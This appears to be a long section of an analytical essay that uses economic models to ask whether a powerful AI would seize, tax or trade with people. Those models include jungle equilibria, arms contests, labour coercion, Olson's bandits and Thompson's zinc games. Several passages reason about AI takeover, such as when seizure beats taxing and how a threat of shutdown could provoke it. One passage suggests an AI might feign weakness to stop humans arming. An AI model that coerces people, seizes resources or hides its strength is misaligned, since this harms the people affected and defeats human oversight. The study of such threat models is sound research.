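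An AI with a modest goal would leave more for others, especially in a growing economy. If the stock of each good rose from 10 units to 14 while each agent's limit stayed at 14 units in total, A and B could each have 7 units of each good, and strength wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, is worrying because it wants more as the supply grows.

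The number of stronger agents also affects how much is left for the weak. Richter and Rubinstein describe a pie that agents share in order of strength, each taking as much as it wants of what remains. If everyone wants 30 per cent of the pie, the three strongest agents get their full share, the fourth gets 10 per cent and the rest get nothing. A thousand AIs that each want a small share could therefore leave people with as little as one AI that wants a large share.

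Piccione and Rubinstein mention that the limit can also be interpreted as how much an agent can protect instead of how much it can enjoy. This suits an AI that has unlimited wants but can protect only a limited amount. But they warn that the equilibrium may then be inefficient, because the strong agent still wants things it cannot hold by force, and both sides might gain by trading for them.

### Taking first and trading afterwards

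Houba and Luttens (2025) study a strong agent in this position in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper. In their example, the weaker of two agents starts with all 4 units of each of two goods. The stronger agent's utility from x units of one good and y units of the other is xy, and the weaker agent's is √x + √y. The stronger agent can seize any bundle with 4x + 3y ≤ 16, but no others. The two can then trade, and the result counts as secure if it cannot be reached by force.

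If taking were the end of the matter, the stronger agent would seize 2 units of x and 2.67 of y, for a utility of 5.33. This is the jungle outcome, but both agents could do better by trading from it. A stronger agent that expects to trade will therefore choose what to seize with the coming negotiation in mind. The best choice depends on who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer:

| Who makes the offer | What the stronger agent seizes | What it holds after trade | Its utility |
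|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | (2, 2.67) | (2.31, 2.31) | 5.33 |
| Stronger agent | (1, 4) | (3.25, 3.25) | 10.56 |

When the stronger agent makes the offer, it first takes all of the second good. This leaves it with the bundle (1, 4), which has a utility of 4 and is worse for it than the jungle bundle. But the weaker agent is now as badly off as force can make it, so it will accept almost any deal. Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle allocation is rarely the right starting point for a theory of exchange.

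The result matters for AI because an AI might be both strong and skilled at bargaining. Such an AI would have reason to seize what people need most, even if it had little use for those things itself, and then sell some of them back. The sale would count as voluntary, given what people had left after the seizure.

Schwarz (2019), in *From Jungle to Civilized Economy*, is more hopeful that markets could arise from force. In this model, strength depends partly on chance. Agents who bargain under the threat of a contest divide the goods by the Talmud rule, an old method for dividing a bankrupt's estate. If one creditor claims the whole estate and another claims half, the rule splits only the disputed half equally, so they get three quarters and one quarter. The resulting allocation is inefficient, but it provides the endowments for a stable market. Schwarz infers that exchange could grow out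 of a lawless state without a social contract or a regulator. In the original jungle model, by contrast, an agent that is certain to win takes everything if its appetite is large enough.

### Waste by the strong

Efficiency also depends on strong agents wanting more of every good until they reach their limit. Suppose there are 2 units of one good and 1 of another, and the strong agent can only use them in pairs, one of each, and doesn't care what happens to the spare unit. In an example of this kind from Houba and colleagues, keeping the spare and leaving it are both equilibria, but keeping it is inefficient because the weaker agent would benefit from having it. To guarantee efficiency, the strong agent would have to give away what it didn't need.

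A gift isn't always enough. In another example from Houba and colleagues, there is one unit of each good. The strong agent can hold only one unit in total and treats the goods as interchangeable, while the weaker agent prefers a balance. If the strong agent holds mostly one good, a one-for-one swap would help the weaker agent and leave the strong agent no worse off. Houba and colleagues leave open whether the strong agent would make the swap. An AI that was indifferent to people would be in the same position, and we can't predict from the model whether it would leave alone the land it had no use for.

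Production makes waste more likely. Piccione and Rubinstein extend the jungle by replacing the fixed stock of goods with the set of bundles that the economy could produce. An equilibrium still exists, and it is efficient in a smooth jungle if the economy can always make a little more of one good by making less of any one other good. But agents in this version only claim finished goods, and the model assumes that somebody arranges production to fit everyone's claims.

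In his closing comments, Piccione points out that strong agents might choose the inputs as well. Suppose that A can bake all the bread it wants with either wood or coal, and that B needs wood to build a house. A doesn't care which fuel it burns, but if it burns the wood, B can't build the house. An AI that had plenty of everything could do a lot of damage this way without wanting anything that people have.

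### Where strength comes from

The jungle model doesn't explain why some agents are stronger than others, and it assumes that taking goods requires no resources. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the market model doesn't explain endowments either, and that it assumes trade and the enforcement of property rights require no resources. This is a fair comparison of the two models, but it is less helpful for thinking about AI, because people build AI systems and can influence how strong they become. Models in which agents must use resources to take and guard goods give quite different answers.

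Richter and Rubinstein show that moving up the power ranking never hurts an agent in the housing jungle, because the agent gets to choose earlier. If agents could change the ranking, they would therefore have no reason to avoid more power, as long as they give up nothing to get it. In a market, by contrast, an agent can end up worse off by starting with a house it likes more, because nobody else may want that house in a trade.

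The ranking also compares individuals, so weaker agents can't join forces to defend themselves. People have usually dealt with strong individuals by joining forces, and copies of an AI could do the same. Agents also can't always be ranked from strongest to weakest. Richter and Rubinstein imagine three agents who differ in agility, speed and strength, where an agent wins a fight by being better in two of the three. The first can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first. They also consider a jungle in which each house has its own ranking of agents. Similarly, AIs might win a struggle over data centres while people win one over farmland. An equilibrium still exists in such a jungle, but there may be more than one.

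*Pareto-minimality in the jungle* (Crettez, 2020) allows agents to be equally strong. Equilibria again exist, but they may be neither unique nor efficient. For instance, two equally strong agents who each hold the house the other prefers can't evict each other, so they stay put unless they trade. A balance of power between people and AIs would give trade a role that it doesn't have in the original jungle. Crettez also asks whether jungle equilibria are as bad as they could be, in the sense that nobody could lose without somebody else gaining. They need not be, because when everyone has a different favourite house, they all get their favourites, and any reshuffle would only do harm.

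All these results assume that agents care only about what they hold themselves. Richter and Rubinstein drop this assumption in a jungle with three houses in a circle, where an agent can force a weaker one to swap houses. Each of the two strongest agents wants to live immediately clockwise of the other. Only one of them can do so at a time, and the other can always get the position it wants by forcing the weakest agent to swap, so no equilibrium exists. An AI that wanted people to have fewer weapons or less computing power would also care about what others hold, so the existence and efficiency theorems would not cover it.

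### Force that needs a justification

Strong agents often need an excuse to take what they want, and *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) models this. Society recognises a list of criteria for deserving something, such as wealth, intelligence or education. An agent can claim an object only if, on at least one criterion, that agent ranks above everyone else who wants it. If several agents qualify, the strongest gets the object.

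With a single criterion that allows no ties, the outcome is the same as if agents chose in the order of that criterion, regardless of strength. If strength is itself an accepted criterion, the outcome is the same as in the plain jungle. Between these cases, a stable assignment may not exist. Rubinstein and Yıldız give an example with three agents and two criteria, in which the strongest agent comes second on both. It can justify a claim against either rival alone, but when both want its object, each beats it on one criterion, and no assignment is stable.

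The jungle equilibrium survives if each agent outranks everyone weaker than itself on at least one criterion. When the criteria allow no ties, this condition is also nearly necessary. If it fails, no efficient equilibrium exists for at least some preferences, except in some special cases. So partly restraining the strong can leave the jungle without an efficient equilibrium, although the weak may still prefer the restraint.

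Laws that applied to both people and AIs would work somewhat like these criteria. But everyone in the model obeys the criteria by assumption, so it can't address thezvi's worry that AIs might agree on rules that leave people out.

### The University of the Jungle

The two authors wrote separate closing comments on the original paper, disagreeing about its purpose. Piccione treats it as a theory of coercion that needs further work. He remarks that firms have no obvious place in an economy without ownership, and that if nobody in the jungle can redistribute power, nobody can redistribute goods either.

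Rubinstein considers the paper largely an exercise in rhetoric. When he presents it, he asks the audience to imagine the first economics class at the University of the Jungle. The teacher there defines an equilibrium and proves that it exists and is efficient, just as teachers elsewhere do for markets. If such theorems can make the jungle look respectable, they aren't a sufficient reason to admire the market.

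He also answers some likely objections. One is that markets encourage people to produce. He replies that the jungle encourages them to become strong, and a society may need strength against invaders. Another is that markets avoid the waste of fighting, but he says the jungle does too when everyone knows who would win. To those who think labour must be an exception, he mentions the long history of slavery. He is not recommending the jungle, but he thinks the choice between the two systems depends on our view of the wealth or power that agents start with.

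Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026), in *The Market and the Jungle*, find a stronger case for the market by adding money and a choice of occupation. Suppose a strong agent values a tool at 1 and a weak agent values it at 10. In the jungle, nobody enforces payments, so the weak agent can't buy the tool and the strong agent keeps it. This is efficient as long as money can't change hands. In a market, the weak agent could buy the tool for 5 and both would gain. When people have the same occupations in both systems, the market always produces at least as much total value.

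But people might choose different occupations in the jungle than in the market. Even then, the market does at least as well in total if every occupation in the jungle is also available in the market and no one can move prices by changing occupation. Carbajal and colleagues use failures of these conditions, such as social exclusion and monopoly, to explain why some groups might opt for the jungle.

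They also show that identical people would all weakly prefer the market to a jungle in which they made the same choices as each other. This result assumes that a lottery ranks people after they have chosen their occupations, so nobody knows their rank in advance. A very capable AI might be able to predict its rank fairly well. In the example with A and B, the stronger agent gets a utility of 25 in the market and 49 in the jungle.

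## Models in which taking has a cost

In the jungle model, the strong use no resources to take from the weak, and the weak can't stop them. Other economists focus on the resources that taking and resisting use up. In their models, agents have less time to produce when they spend time taking or guarding, so even the stronger side can end up worse off than it would be under secure property.

### Two ways of making a living

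In *The Dark Side of the Force* (1994), Jack Hirshleifer complained that economists had studied only half of economic life. He quoted Vilfredo Pareto, who divided human effort into producing goods and taking goods that others have produced. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, which shaped the mainstream tradition, has no index entry for crime, war or politics. But robbers also face scarcity and choose between options, and their choices affect everyone else's. Hirshleifer concluded that the usual tools of economics should work for conflict too. He also thought that the threat of force affects peaceful decisions, since it makes little sense to plant a crop that you can't protect.

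In this literature, appropriation means effort spent taking others' goods or guarding one's own, so making locks counts as well as making crowbars. In Herschel Grossman's 1995 paper on Robin Hood, which Piccione and Rubinstein cite as a forerunner, agents divide their effort between production and illegal appropriation. Trygve Haavelmo had built a general equilibrium model of this choice in 1954, but according to *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), his model had no discernible impact.

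### From arms to odds

In the earlier comparison between seizure and trade, the chance that seizure succeeds was simply a number, as was the chance of takeover in Growiec and Prettner's model. Models of conflict derive this chance from what each side spends. They do so with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the prize or its chance of winning. In the most common version, side 1 wins with probability

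p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' arms and m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent wins 59 per cent of the time if m is one half, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the formula can come from luck in battle. If each side's performance is its arms multiplied by a random factor of a certain kind, this formula gives the odds, and m is higher when luck matters less.

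One side's arms may also be better, perhaps because it is defending. With m equal to 1, this can be written as

p₁ = kG₁ / (kG₁ + G₂)

so k = 9 means that side 1 would win nine times out of ten if both had the same quantity of arms.

A rival formula makes the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of the ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(G₁ − G₂)))

The choice between the formulas matters most when one side has no arms. Under the ratio formula, that side always loses to an opponent with any arms, whereas under the difference formula with c = 0.1, it still has a 27 per cent chance of winning against an opponent with 10 units. Economists mostly use the ratio formula, largely for mathematical convenience. Under the difference formula, several standard models have no equilibrium in which each side chooses a definite quantity of arms.

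### Two agents with 100 units each

As an illustration, suppose two agents have 100 units of effort each, and a unit of effort can make either one unit of goods or one unit of arms. They pool all the goods and divide them according to the ratio formula with m equal to 1. Agent i ends with

Vᵢ = pᵢ × (200 − G₁ − G₂)

If they are equally good at fighting, each makes 50 units of arms. At that point, one more unit of arms would raise an agent's share of the pool by half a percentage point, worth half a unit of goods. It would also shrink the pool by one unit, and the agent's half of that loss would cancel the gain. Each ends up with half of a pool of 100, or 50, but would have 100 if property were secure. Neither agent can gain by disarming alone. An agent that cut its arms to 25 would get a third of a pool of 125, or about 42.

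The table shows how the result changes with side 1's advantage and side 2's ability to resist.

| | Side 1's arms | Side 2's arms | Side 1 ends with | Side 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal skill | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Side 1's arms nine times as effective | 25 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Equal skill, but side 2 can make at most 10 arms | 35 | 10 | 121 | 35 |
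| Side 2 cannot arm | almost 0 | 0 | almost 200 | almost 0 |

In the third row, side 1 gets three quarters of the pool, but it would still be better off with secure property. This is true however effective its arms are, because its payoff, 100 × √k/(1 + √k), is always less than 100. If its arms were 10,000 times as effective as side 2's, the two sides would end with 99 and 1. Side 1 would gain nothing from ruining side 2, because an agent that expects to lose whatever it makes puts its effort into arms and leaves little to take.

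Arming would use up half of what the two sides in the example could have produced, even if they never fought. So Rubinstein's point that the jungle avoids the waste of fighting when everyone knows who would win doesn't apply here.

The last two rows are very different. If side 2 cannot arm at all, side 1 takes nearly everything with a tiny force. Even if side 2 can arm, side 1 does better than under secure property when the two sides are equally skilled and side 2 can make no more than about 17 units of arms. So the result depends much more on whether the weaker side can resist than on how good the stronger side's weapons are. People might be unable to resist an AI that already controlled the factories and networks they would need for their defence.

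### A prize that doesn't need producing

Side 2's refusal to produce protects it only if side 1 wants what it produces. Yudkowsky's superintelligence wants land and sunlight, which exist whether or not anybody works. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also analyse a contest over a fixed prize, and the example is easy to adapt. Let the 200 units be land, half of which belongs to each side under secure property, and let each side pay for arms out of other income:

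Vᵢ = pᵢ × 200 − Gᵢ

If both sides' arms are equally effective, each side again spends 50 on arms and ends with 50. If side 1's arms are nine times as effective, each side spends 18, and side 1 ends with 162 while side 2 ends with 2. Lawlessness now benefits side 1 whenever its arms are more than about 2.4 times as effective. An AI that wanted people's output would therefore have a much weaker reason to attack than one that wanted their land.

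Defenders often have an advantage, which would make k smaller. Houba and Luttens mention a model by Catherine Hafer in which repeated conflict over land gradually favours its current holders, even though attack and defence are equally effective. Something like property can then emerge without a state, though the two sides in Hafer's model start as equals.

### When the rich and productive lose

If one side in the contest over output starts with 140 units of effort and the other with 60, and they are equally skilled at fighting, each still makes 50 units of arms and ends with 50. The richer side loses 90 and the poorer side loses 10. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has little to gain from production compared with what it can take, so it devotes a larger share of its effort to arms. But in this example, a side with less than a third of its rival's resources runs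 out of effort before it can match the rival's arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the paradox may also fail when the two sides' work is complementary.

Being productive can also be a disadvantage. Suppose both sides have 100 units of effort and equal skill with arms, but side 1 can make four goods per unit of effort while side 2 makes one. Side 1 gives up four goods for each unit of arms and side 2 gives up only one, so side 1 makes 42 units of arms and side 2 makes 83. Side 2 wins two thirds of the pooled goods. It ends with 167 goods, compared with 100 under secure property, while side 1 ends with 83 instead of 400. Kings and knights were likewise rich because they specialised in violence rather than because they produced much. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, also finds that an agent's power is inversely related to the market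 value of its resources, other things being equal.

AI may be better at fighting as well as producing, so its productivity doesn't imply that it will be weak. Suppose side 1 is b times as good at producing and its arms are k times as effective. As long as both sides still produce something, side 1's share of the pool is √k/(√k + √b). It gets more than half only if its advantage in fighting is larger than its advantage in producing. This is Ricardo's comparative advantage again, with fighting as one of the two goods. The formula doesn't apply when the gap in productivity is very large, because side 2 then puts all its effort into arms.

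Skaperdas also finds that two agents can avoid conflict without property rights, even if they meet only once, and that they can cooperate while one dominates the other. So the absence of open conflict doesn't mean that the agents are on equal terms.

### Theft inside general equilibrium

These examples have two agents and no prices. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, working paper 2008, final version 2011) puts appropriation inside a standard general equilibrium model of a small trading economy. The economy has two industries, one of which uses more capital per worker than the other, and world markets set the prices of their products. The paper adds a third sector, whose workers produce nothing and take a share of what the two industries produce.

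Write L for the number of workers, Lₐ for those who steal and A(Lₐ) for the share of income they take altogether. Additional thieves increase this share by less and less, because they get in each other's way. If w is the wage, K the stock of capital and r what each unit of capital earns, the number of thieves settles where

A(Lₐ)/Lₐ × [rK + w(L − Lₐ)] = [1 − A(Lₐ)] × w

The left side is what each thief gets, and the right side is what an honest worker keeps after theft. If one were larger, workers would change occupation. The model's other four equations are the usual conditions that firms make no profit and that all capital and labour are in use. So a market model can include theft by adding one equation, provided that the thieves are part of the labour market.

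For example, suppose 100 workers could earn 1 each, capital earns 100, and thieves take a share of total income equal to 2 per cent times the square root of their number. There are then 16 thieves, who take 8 per cent, and thieves and honest workers each end up with 0.92. If the capital-intensive industry booms, so that capital earns 150 and the wage falls to 0.9, the number of thieves rises to about 28 and their share to nearly 11 per cent. Total income grows by only about 30, compared with 40 if there were no theft.

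Dal Bó and Dal Bó's main result is that a boom in capital-intensive industry increases conflict, while one in labour-intensive industry reduces it. They report that this pattern fits Colombia, where violence rose both when coffee prices fell and when oil prices rose. In some cases, a boom increases theft so much that everyone ends up worse off.

The first welfare theorem fails in this economy. A firm that hires another worker also removes a potential thief, but nobody pays the firm for that. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that a tax on capital that pays for a wage subsidy can make everyone better off, although it distorts prices. A lump-sum transfer, which the second welfare theorem relies on, would not reduce theft because it doesn't change the reward for honest work.

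If AI is a form of capital that raises the value of capital and lowers the value of labour, their result implies that more people would steal from the owners of AI. Kulveit and Yudkowsky worry about a different danger. The result also holds only if theft uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. AI systems that could break into accounts or defraud people on their own would make theft capital-intensive, so the result would no longer follow.

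### Contracts signed under threat

Taking labour differs from stealing goods because a person who is forced to work still decides how hard to try. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) analyse this problem in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, starting from the observation that most labour through most of history involved force or the threat of it.

In their model, an employer chooses an amount of force, g, and offers a worker a contract. The contract sets a wage and a punishment for each of two results, success and failure. The worker can refuse and escape to some alternative worth ū, but suffers harm g on the way out. So the worker accepts if

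expected wage − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ ū − g

When g is zero, this is the ordinary condition for voluntary participation. Force lowers the right-hand side, so the worker accepts terms they would otherwise have rejected. Economists call the condition the participation constraint, and it holds in both cases.

Suppose, in a simple case without punishments, that a worker could get 10 elsewhere and the job requires effort that costs them 2. A free worker would need a wage of 12, but an employer who can do 6 units of harm to anyone who refuses has to pay only 6. If the means of doing harm cost the employer 1, the employer gains 5 and the worker loses 6. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show more generally that coercion always reduces the two sides' total welfare, because the employer spends resources on force merely to transfer income from the worker.

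Coercion makes people work harder in the model. An employer who wants hard work pays workers when they succeed, and hard workers succeed often, so the employer has to pay often. Force reduces each payment. If the worker succeeds nine times in ten, cutting the payment by one unit saves 0.9 on average, but it saves only 0.5 if the worker succeeds half the time. So force is most profitable when the employer wants the most effort. For the same reason, more productive employers use more force, and their workers are worse off, whereas free workers usually gain from working for a productive firm. A market in which employers buy and sell slaves can therefore do harm, because slaves tend to end up with the more productive owners, who coerce them more.

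A very productive AI that needed human work would therefore have a strong reason to coerce people. But if machines could do the work for almost nothing, as in Restrepo's long run, forcing people to do it wouldn't be worth the expense. Between these extremes, cheaper machine labour could increase or reduce coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a shortage of workers increases coercion by raising the price of what workers make, and reduces it by improving their alternatives. Cheaper machine labour would lower both that price and the value of the alternatives, so coercion would increase if the alternatives lost more value than the product did.

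### Why both sides should want a deal

War usually destroys things, so two sides who could foresee its result would do better to divide the goods in the same proportions without fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give two more reasons to settle. Most people dislike large gambles, and the winner of a war may end up with an unbalanced mix of resources, such as a lot of land but nobody to farm it.

A deal doesn't remove the need for arms, because what each side can demand depends on how it would do in a war. How much the sides spend on arms depends on how they bargain. If φ is the fraction of the goods that would survive a war, splitting the gains from peace equally gives side 1 a share of

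φp₁ + ½(1 − φ)

The first term is what side 1 could expect from fighting, and the second is half of what the war would have destroyed. Arms affect only the first term. So the more destructive war is, the less a side gains by arming for the negotiations.

With 100 units of effort each, equal skill, and a war that would destroy half of the goods, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| | Each side's arms | Each side ends with |
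|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 25 on average |
| Division according to the odds of winning | 50 | 50 |
| Equal split of the gains from peace | 33 | 67 |
| Secure property | 0 | 100 |

Customs that reduce the influence of threats in bargaining can therefore save considerable resources, even where no authority enforces them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas doubt that such customs could replace arms entirely, since each side needs arms in case talks fail.

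### Promises that the strong cannot make

One explanation of why wars still happen is that neither side knows how strong the other is. They can't simply tell each other, since each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, building on work by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, are more interested in wars that occur even though both sides know everything relevant.

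In the earlier example where side 1's arms were nine times as effective, the two sides ended with 75 and 25. Both could gain by disarming, because the pool would grow to 200 and they might agree to split it 130 to 70. But side 1 has no way to commit to that split. Once side 2 had given up its arms, side 1 could take nearly all of the pool. Side 2 can foresee this, so it keeps its 75 units of arms, and both sides lose the gain from disarming.

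Private parties solve this problem by going to court. The Coase theorem says that people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient result, whoever holds the rights at the start. In 2003 Acemoglu argued that there is no political version of this theorem, in which rulers and subjects bargain their way to efficient policies, because nobody can enforce the bargain against the ruler. A ruler can promise restraint in return for payment, but can still break the promise afterwards. An AI stronger than any court would have the same difficulty making binding promises.

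The problem is worse when fighting can change who is strong later. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, two equally strong sides want the resource that arrives in each period. They can settle now and arm again next period, or fight now, after which the loser disappears and the winner has everything without needing arms.

Suppose war destroys 10 per cent of the resource in both periods, and both sides value the two periods equally. Fighting gives each side an even chance of winning 360 units, worth 180 on average. Settling gives each side 100 now and 100 next period, minus 45 for next period's arms, or 155 in total. Each side has already paid for this period's arms either way. So both prefer war. An agreement never to arm again would give each side 200, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

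In general, they prefer war when

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

where λ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much they value next period's income against this period's. With m equal to 1, they fight if war destroys less than 20 per cent when λ is 1, but only if it destroys less than about 14 per cent when λ is one half. Patience makes war more likely because the winner saves on arms later. In Thompson's argument, by contrast, patience protects people, because a patient AI waits for them to produce more. Thompson's AI has far less to fear from the people it leaves alone. Patience could work either way for a real AI, depending on whether it regarded people mainly as a source of income or as a threat.

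A temporary lead is especially dangerous. Suppose one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning now but expects the two sides to be equal next period, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the 400 units available over the two periods. Fighting is worth 288 units to the leading side, which is 90 per cent of the 320 that would survive. If its rival handed over all 200 units today, peace would be worth 260, made up of those 200 and next period's 60 (100 minus 40 for arms). The rival therefore cannot hand over enough today to prevent war. A further transfer next period would make up the difference, but by then the rival will be strong enough to refuse. People who could still shut down an AI, but expected to lose that ability, would be in the leading side's position, as would an AI whose advantage might not last.

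An AI might find it easier than a king to make binding promises, if its developers could design it to keep them and outsiders could check the design. But an AI that could modify itself or train a successor might be able to escape its promises.

### What nobody can measure yet

All these results depend on numbers that someone would have to estimate. The most obvious is k, the relative effectiveness of AI and human arms. In the contest over land, the stronger side starts to gain from lawlessness when k passes about 2.4, and nobody knows whether k for a future AI would be above or below that value. A single number may not be enough, since an AI could be far better than people at breaking into computers but no better at holding territory.

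The outcome also depends on m. If m is high, a small lead in arms is almost always decisive, so both sides arm heavily and whoever gets ahead wins nearly everything. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any contest success function, even though there have been many wars to estimate one from. There is no comparable record of contests between people and AI systems.

Other inputs depend on what an AI would want and how it would see its situation: whether it would value people's output or only their land and energy, how much of the prize a war would destroy, and how it would weigh later gains against present ones. The coercion model also depends on what human work will be worth and what people could do instead.

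The most important input may be whether people would know they were in a contest. In the arming example, side 2 makes 75 units of arms because it knows exactly what side 1 can do. Human rivals usually want to look strong in negotiations, but an AI that people could still shut down might prefer to look weak. If side 2 believed its property was secure and made no arms, side 1 could take almost all 200 units, even with arms no better than those side 2 would have made.

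## The case that a stronger AI would tax or trade

Thompson claims that even an overwhelmingly strong AI would often tax people or trade with them. His claim depends on the AI wanting goods that people haven't made yet. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, first circulated his paper in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Most of the paper's logic comes from older work on bandits and kings.

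### Bandits who settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why most people in the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang's territory in 1920s China apparently preferred him, despite his heavy taxes, to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed them and moved on. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take from the same people every year, and he collects more in total if they have a reason to keep producing. Olson called this stake in their future output an encompassing interest.

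Suppose people produce 160 units a year when nobody taxes them and 160 × (1 − t) when a ruler takes a share t of their output. The ruler's revenue is then

160 × t × (1 − t)

which is highest when t is one half. People produce 80 and the ruler gets 40. If the ruler took three quarters, people would produce only 40 and the ruler would get 30. A ruler who keeps half of all output also gains from roads and public order, and will spend on them until the last unit spent adds only two units to output. Everyone together would gain from spending more, until the last unit added only one.

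Olson's ruler acts out of self-interest, raising taxes until any further increase would hurt even him. Once he has enough to eat, he still wants armies, prestige and more territory. This makes Olson's argument more useful for AI than Piccione and Rubinstein's, which relies on limited appetites. Even an AI that wants as much as possible can have a reason for restraint, because it loses the most by ruining a source of income. Martin McGuire and Olson published the formal proofs in 1996.

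### Three games with zinc

Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He analyses four games, treating humanity as a single player that is weaker in each successive game.

In the first game, people can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people either let the theft go or recover the zinc and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on the AI's electricity. The AI does best by stealing unpunished, next best by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished. After a theft, people lose H if they let it go and C if they punish it. They will punish when C is less than H, and an AI that foresees this will buy. If people would lose 20 by punishing, the AI won't commit a theft that would lose them 50 if they let it go, but it will commit one that would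 lose them 10.

Thompson accepts this, since societies tolerate some crime too. But an AI that could choose the size of each theft might steal 10 units ten times, and no single theft would be worth punishing. People who looked ahead would punish the first theft to discourage the rest, but they have no reason to do so in a game played only once.

In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each AI controls its own territory and can't rob the others. The game repeats forever. In each period, the AI buys, steals everything or skims off a part, and people then stay, try to punish it, or move part of their productive capacity to a rival. People lose more by moving than by staying with an AI that skims, but less than by staying with one that steals everything, so they stay if the AI skims and leave for good if it ever steals everything.

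The third game has a single AI, and people have no moves, so they cannot escape it. In each period, the AI buys from people, taxes them or steals everything. But after a full seizure, people produce less, either because they no longer have a reason to work or because the seizure destroyed what they worked with.

In the second and third games, the AI can take a large haul S once and then a small income s every year, or a moderate tax T every year. (In the earlier formula about seizure, T stood for the gain from trade.) Thompson ranks the AI's yearly payoffs S > T > s > E, where E is what it gains by buying at the market price. Since E comes last, the AI never trades in either game, however patient it is. People hand over part of their output every year and get nothing for it, so voluntary participation fails. Thompson describes the tax as a kind of theft. He claims only that people would avoid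 the worst outcome, not that the market would return.

### How patient is patient enough

The AI's choice depends on its discount factor, λ. Taxing for ever is worth

T + λT + λ²T + … = T / (1 − λ)

while a full seizure is worth

S + λs + λ²s + … = S + λs / (1 − λ)

Multiplying both by 1 − λ and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, seizure brings the AI 60 more than taxing this year and 30 less in every later year, so the threshold discount factor is 60/90, or two thirds. At a discount factor of 0.5, seizure is worth 110 to the AI and taxing 80, so it would seize. At 0.8, seizure is worth 140 and taxing 200, so it would tax.

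Thompson expects an AI to pass this test easily. It has no natural lifespan and can be restored from a backup, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. However, an agent's patience depends on more than how long it will live.

Another is how fast its wealth can grow. An AI that cares equally about every year will still prefer income now if it can invest it. A discount factor of two thirds corresponds to a return of 50 per cent a year, at which the extra 60 from seizure would earn exactly the 30 a year that the AI gives up. If its factories and computers doubled every year, its discount factor would be one half, and it would seize. So people who expect AI to cause explosive growth should expect it to be less patient, at least while the growth lasts.

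Whether a ruler taxes or seizes also depends on how secure he is. In Olson's account, a ruler who cares only about the coming year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, which makes him a roving bandit again. His subjects therefore had good reason to sincerely wish the king a long life, and they gained from having an heir he cared about. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing control. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, just under the threshold. So if people might some day be able to shut the AI down, but couldn't do it at once, that prospect could provoke the seizure they feared. A successor with the same goals would make the AI more patient, as an heir does a king.

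Trust affects how much a tax raises. Thompson suggests that an AI might limit its own share or promise due process, because people who felt safe would produce more. Olson, like Acemoglu, doubts that an absolute ruler can make binding promises. If people feared a seizure and produced so little that T fell from 40 to 25, the threshold would rise to 0.83. Their fear could then lead to the seizure, even if the AI would have kept taxing people who trusted it.

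### Somewhere to run

Thompson's condition is the same whether people can flee or not. Rivals help if they let more people leave, because this lowers s. If everyone could leave, s would be zero and the threshold would drop from 0.67 to 0.6. But rivals also lower T, the amount an AI can skim before people would rather move. If competition cut T from 40 to 20, the threshold would be 0.8 even with s at zero. So competition would get people a better deal from a patient AI but also make seizure more tempting. Thompson treats T and s as fixed, so this trade-off doesn't appear in his analysis.

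He also assumes that at least one rival takes less than everything, and suggests that it might need less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. A patient rival would also have its own reason to spare newcomers who could pay tax. But people can bring their skills with them but not their mines, farms or power stations. The rivals could also agree to turn refugees away, which, as Thompson notes, would put people back under a monopolist. If the AI wanted the territory more than its inhabitants, their leaving would not punish it.

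### When the land is worth more than the people

That last possibility is the most serious problem for the argument. In Thompson's model, s is what the AI can still take from people after it has ruined them. But it would also have their land, energy and materials, and it could use them itself. Any yearly income from doing so belongs in s. With S = 100 and T = 40, the threshold changes as follows:

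| Yearly income after seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | no value is high enough |

If the AI can earn at least T a year from what it seized, it will seize no matter how patient it is. If this income, s, is higher than T, patience strengthens the AI's reason to seize, because a patient AI cares more about the extra income in later years. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that T is greater than s.

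He defends the assumption in a footnote about comparative advantage, arguing that an AI's processing power might be better used for nanomachines or interstellar engineering, so it would leave zinc to people. This gives the AI a reason not to make the zinc itself, but it could replace the people with machines that used the same land and energy. In Armstrong's example, the AI could tax a person at most one video for energy that would let it make 500.

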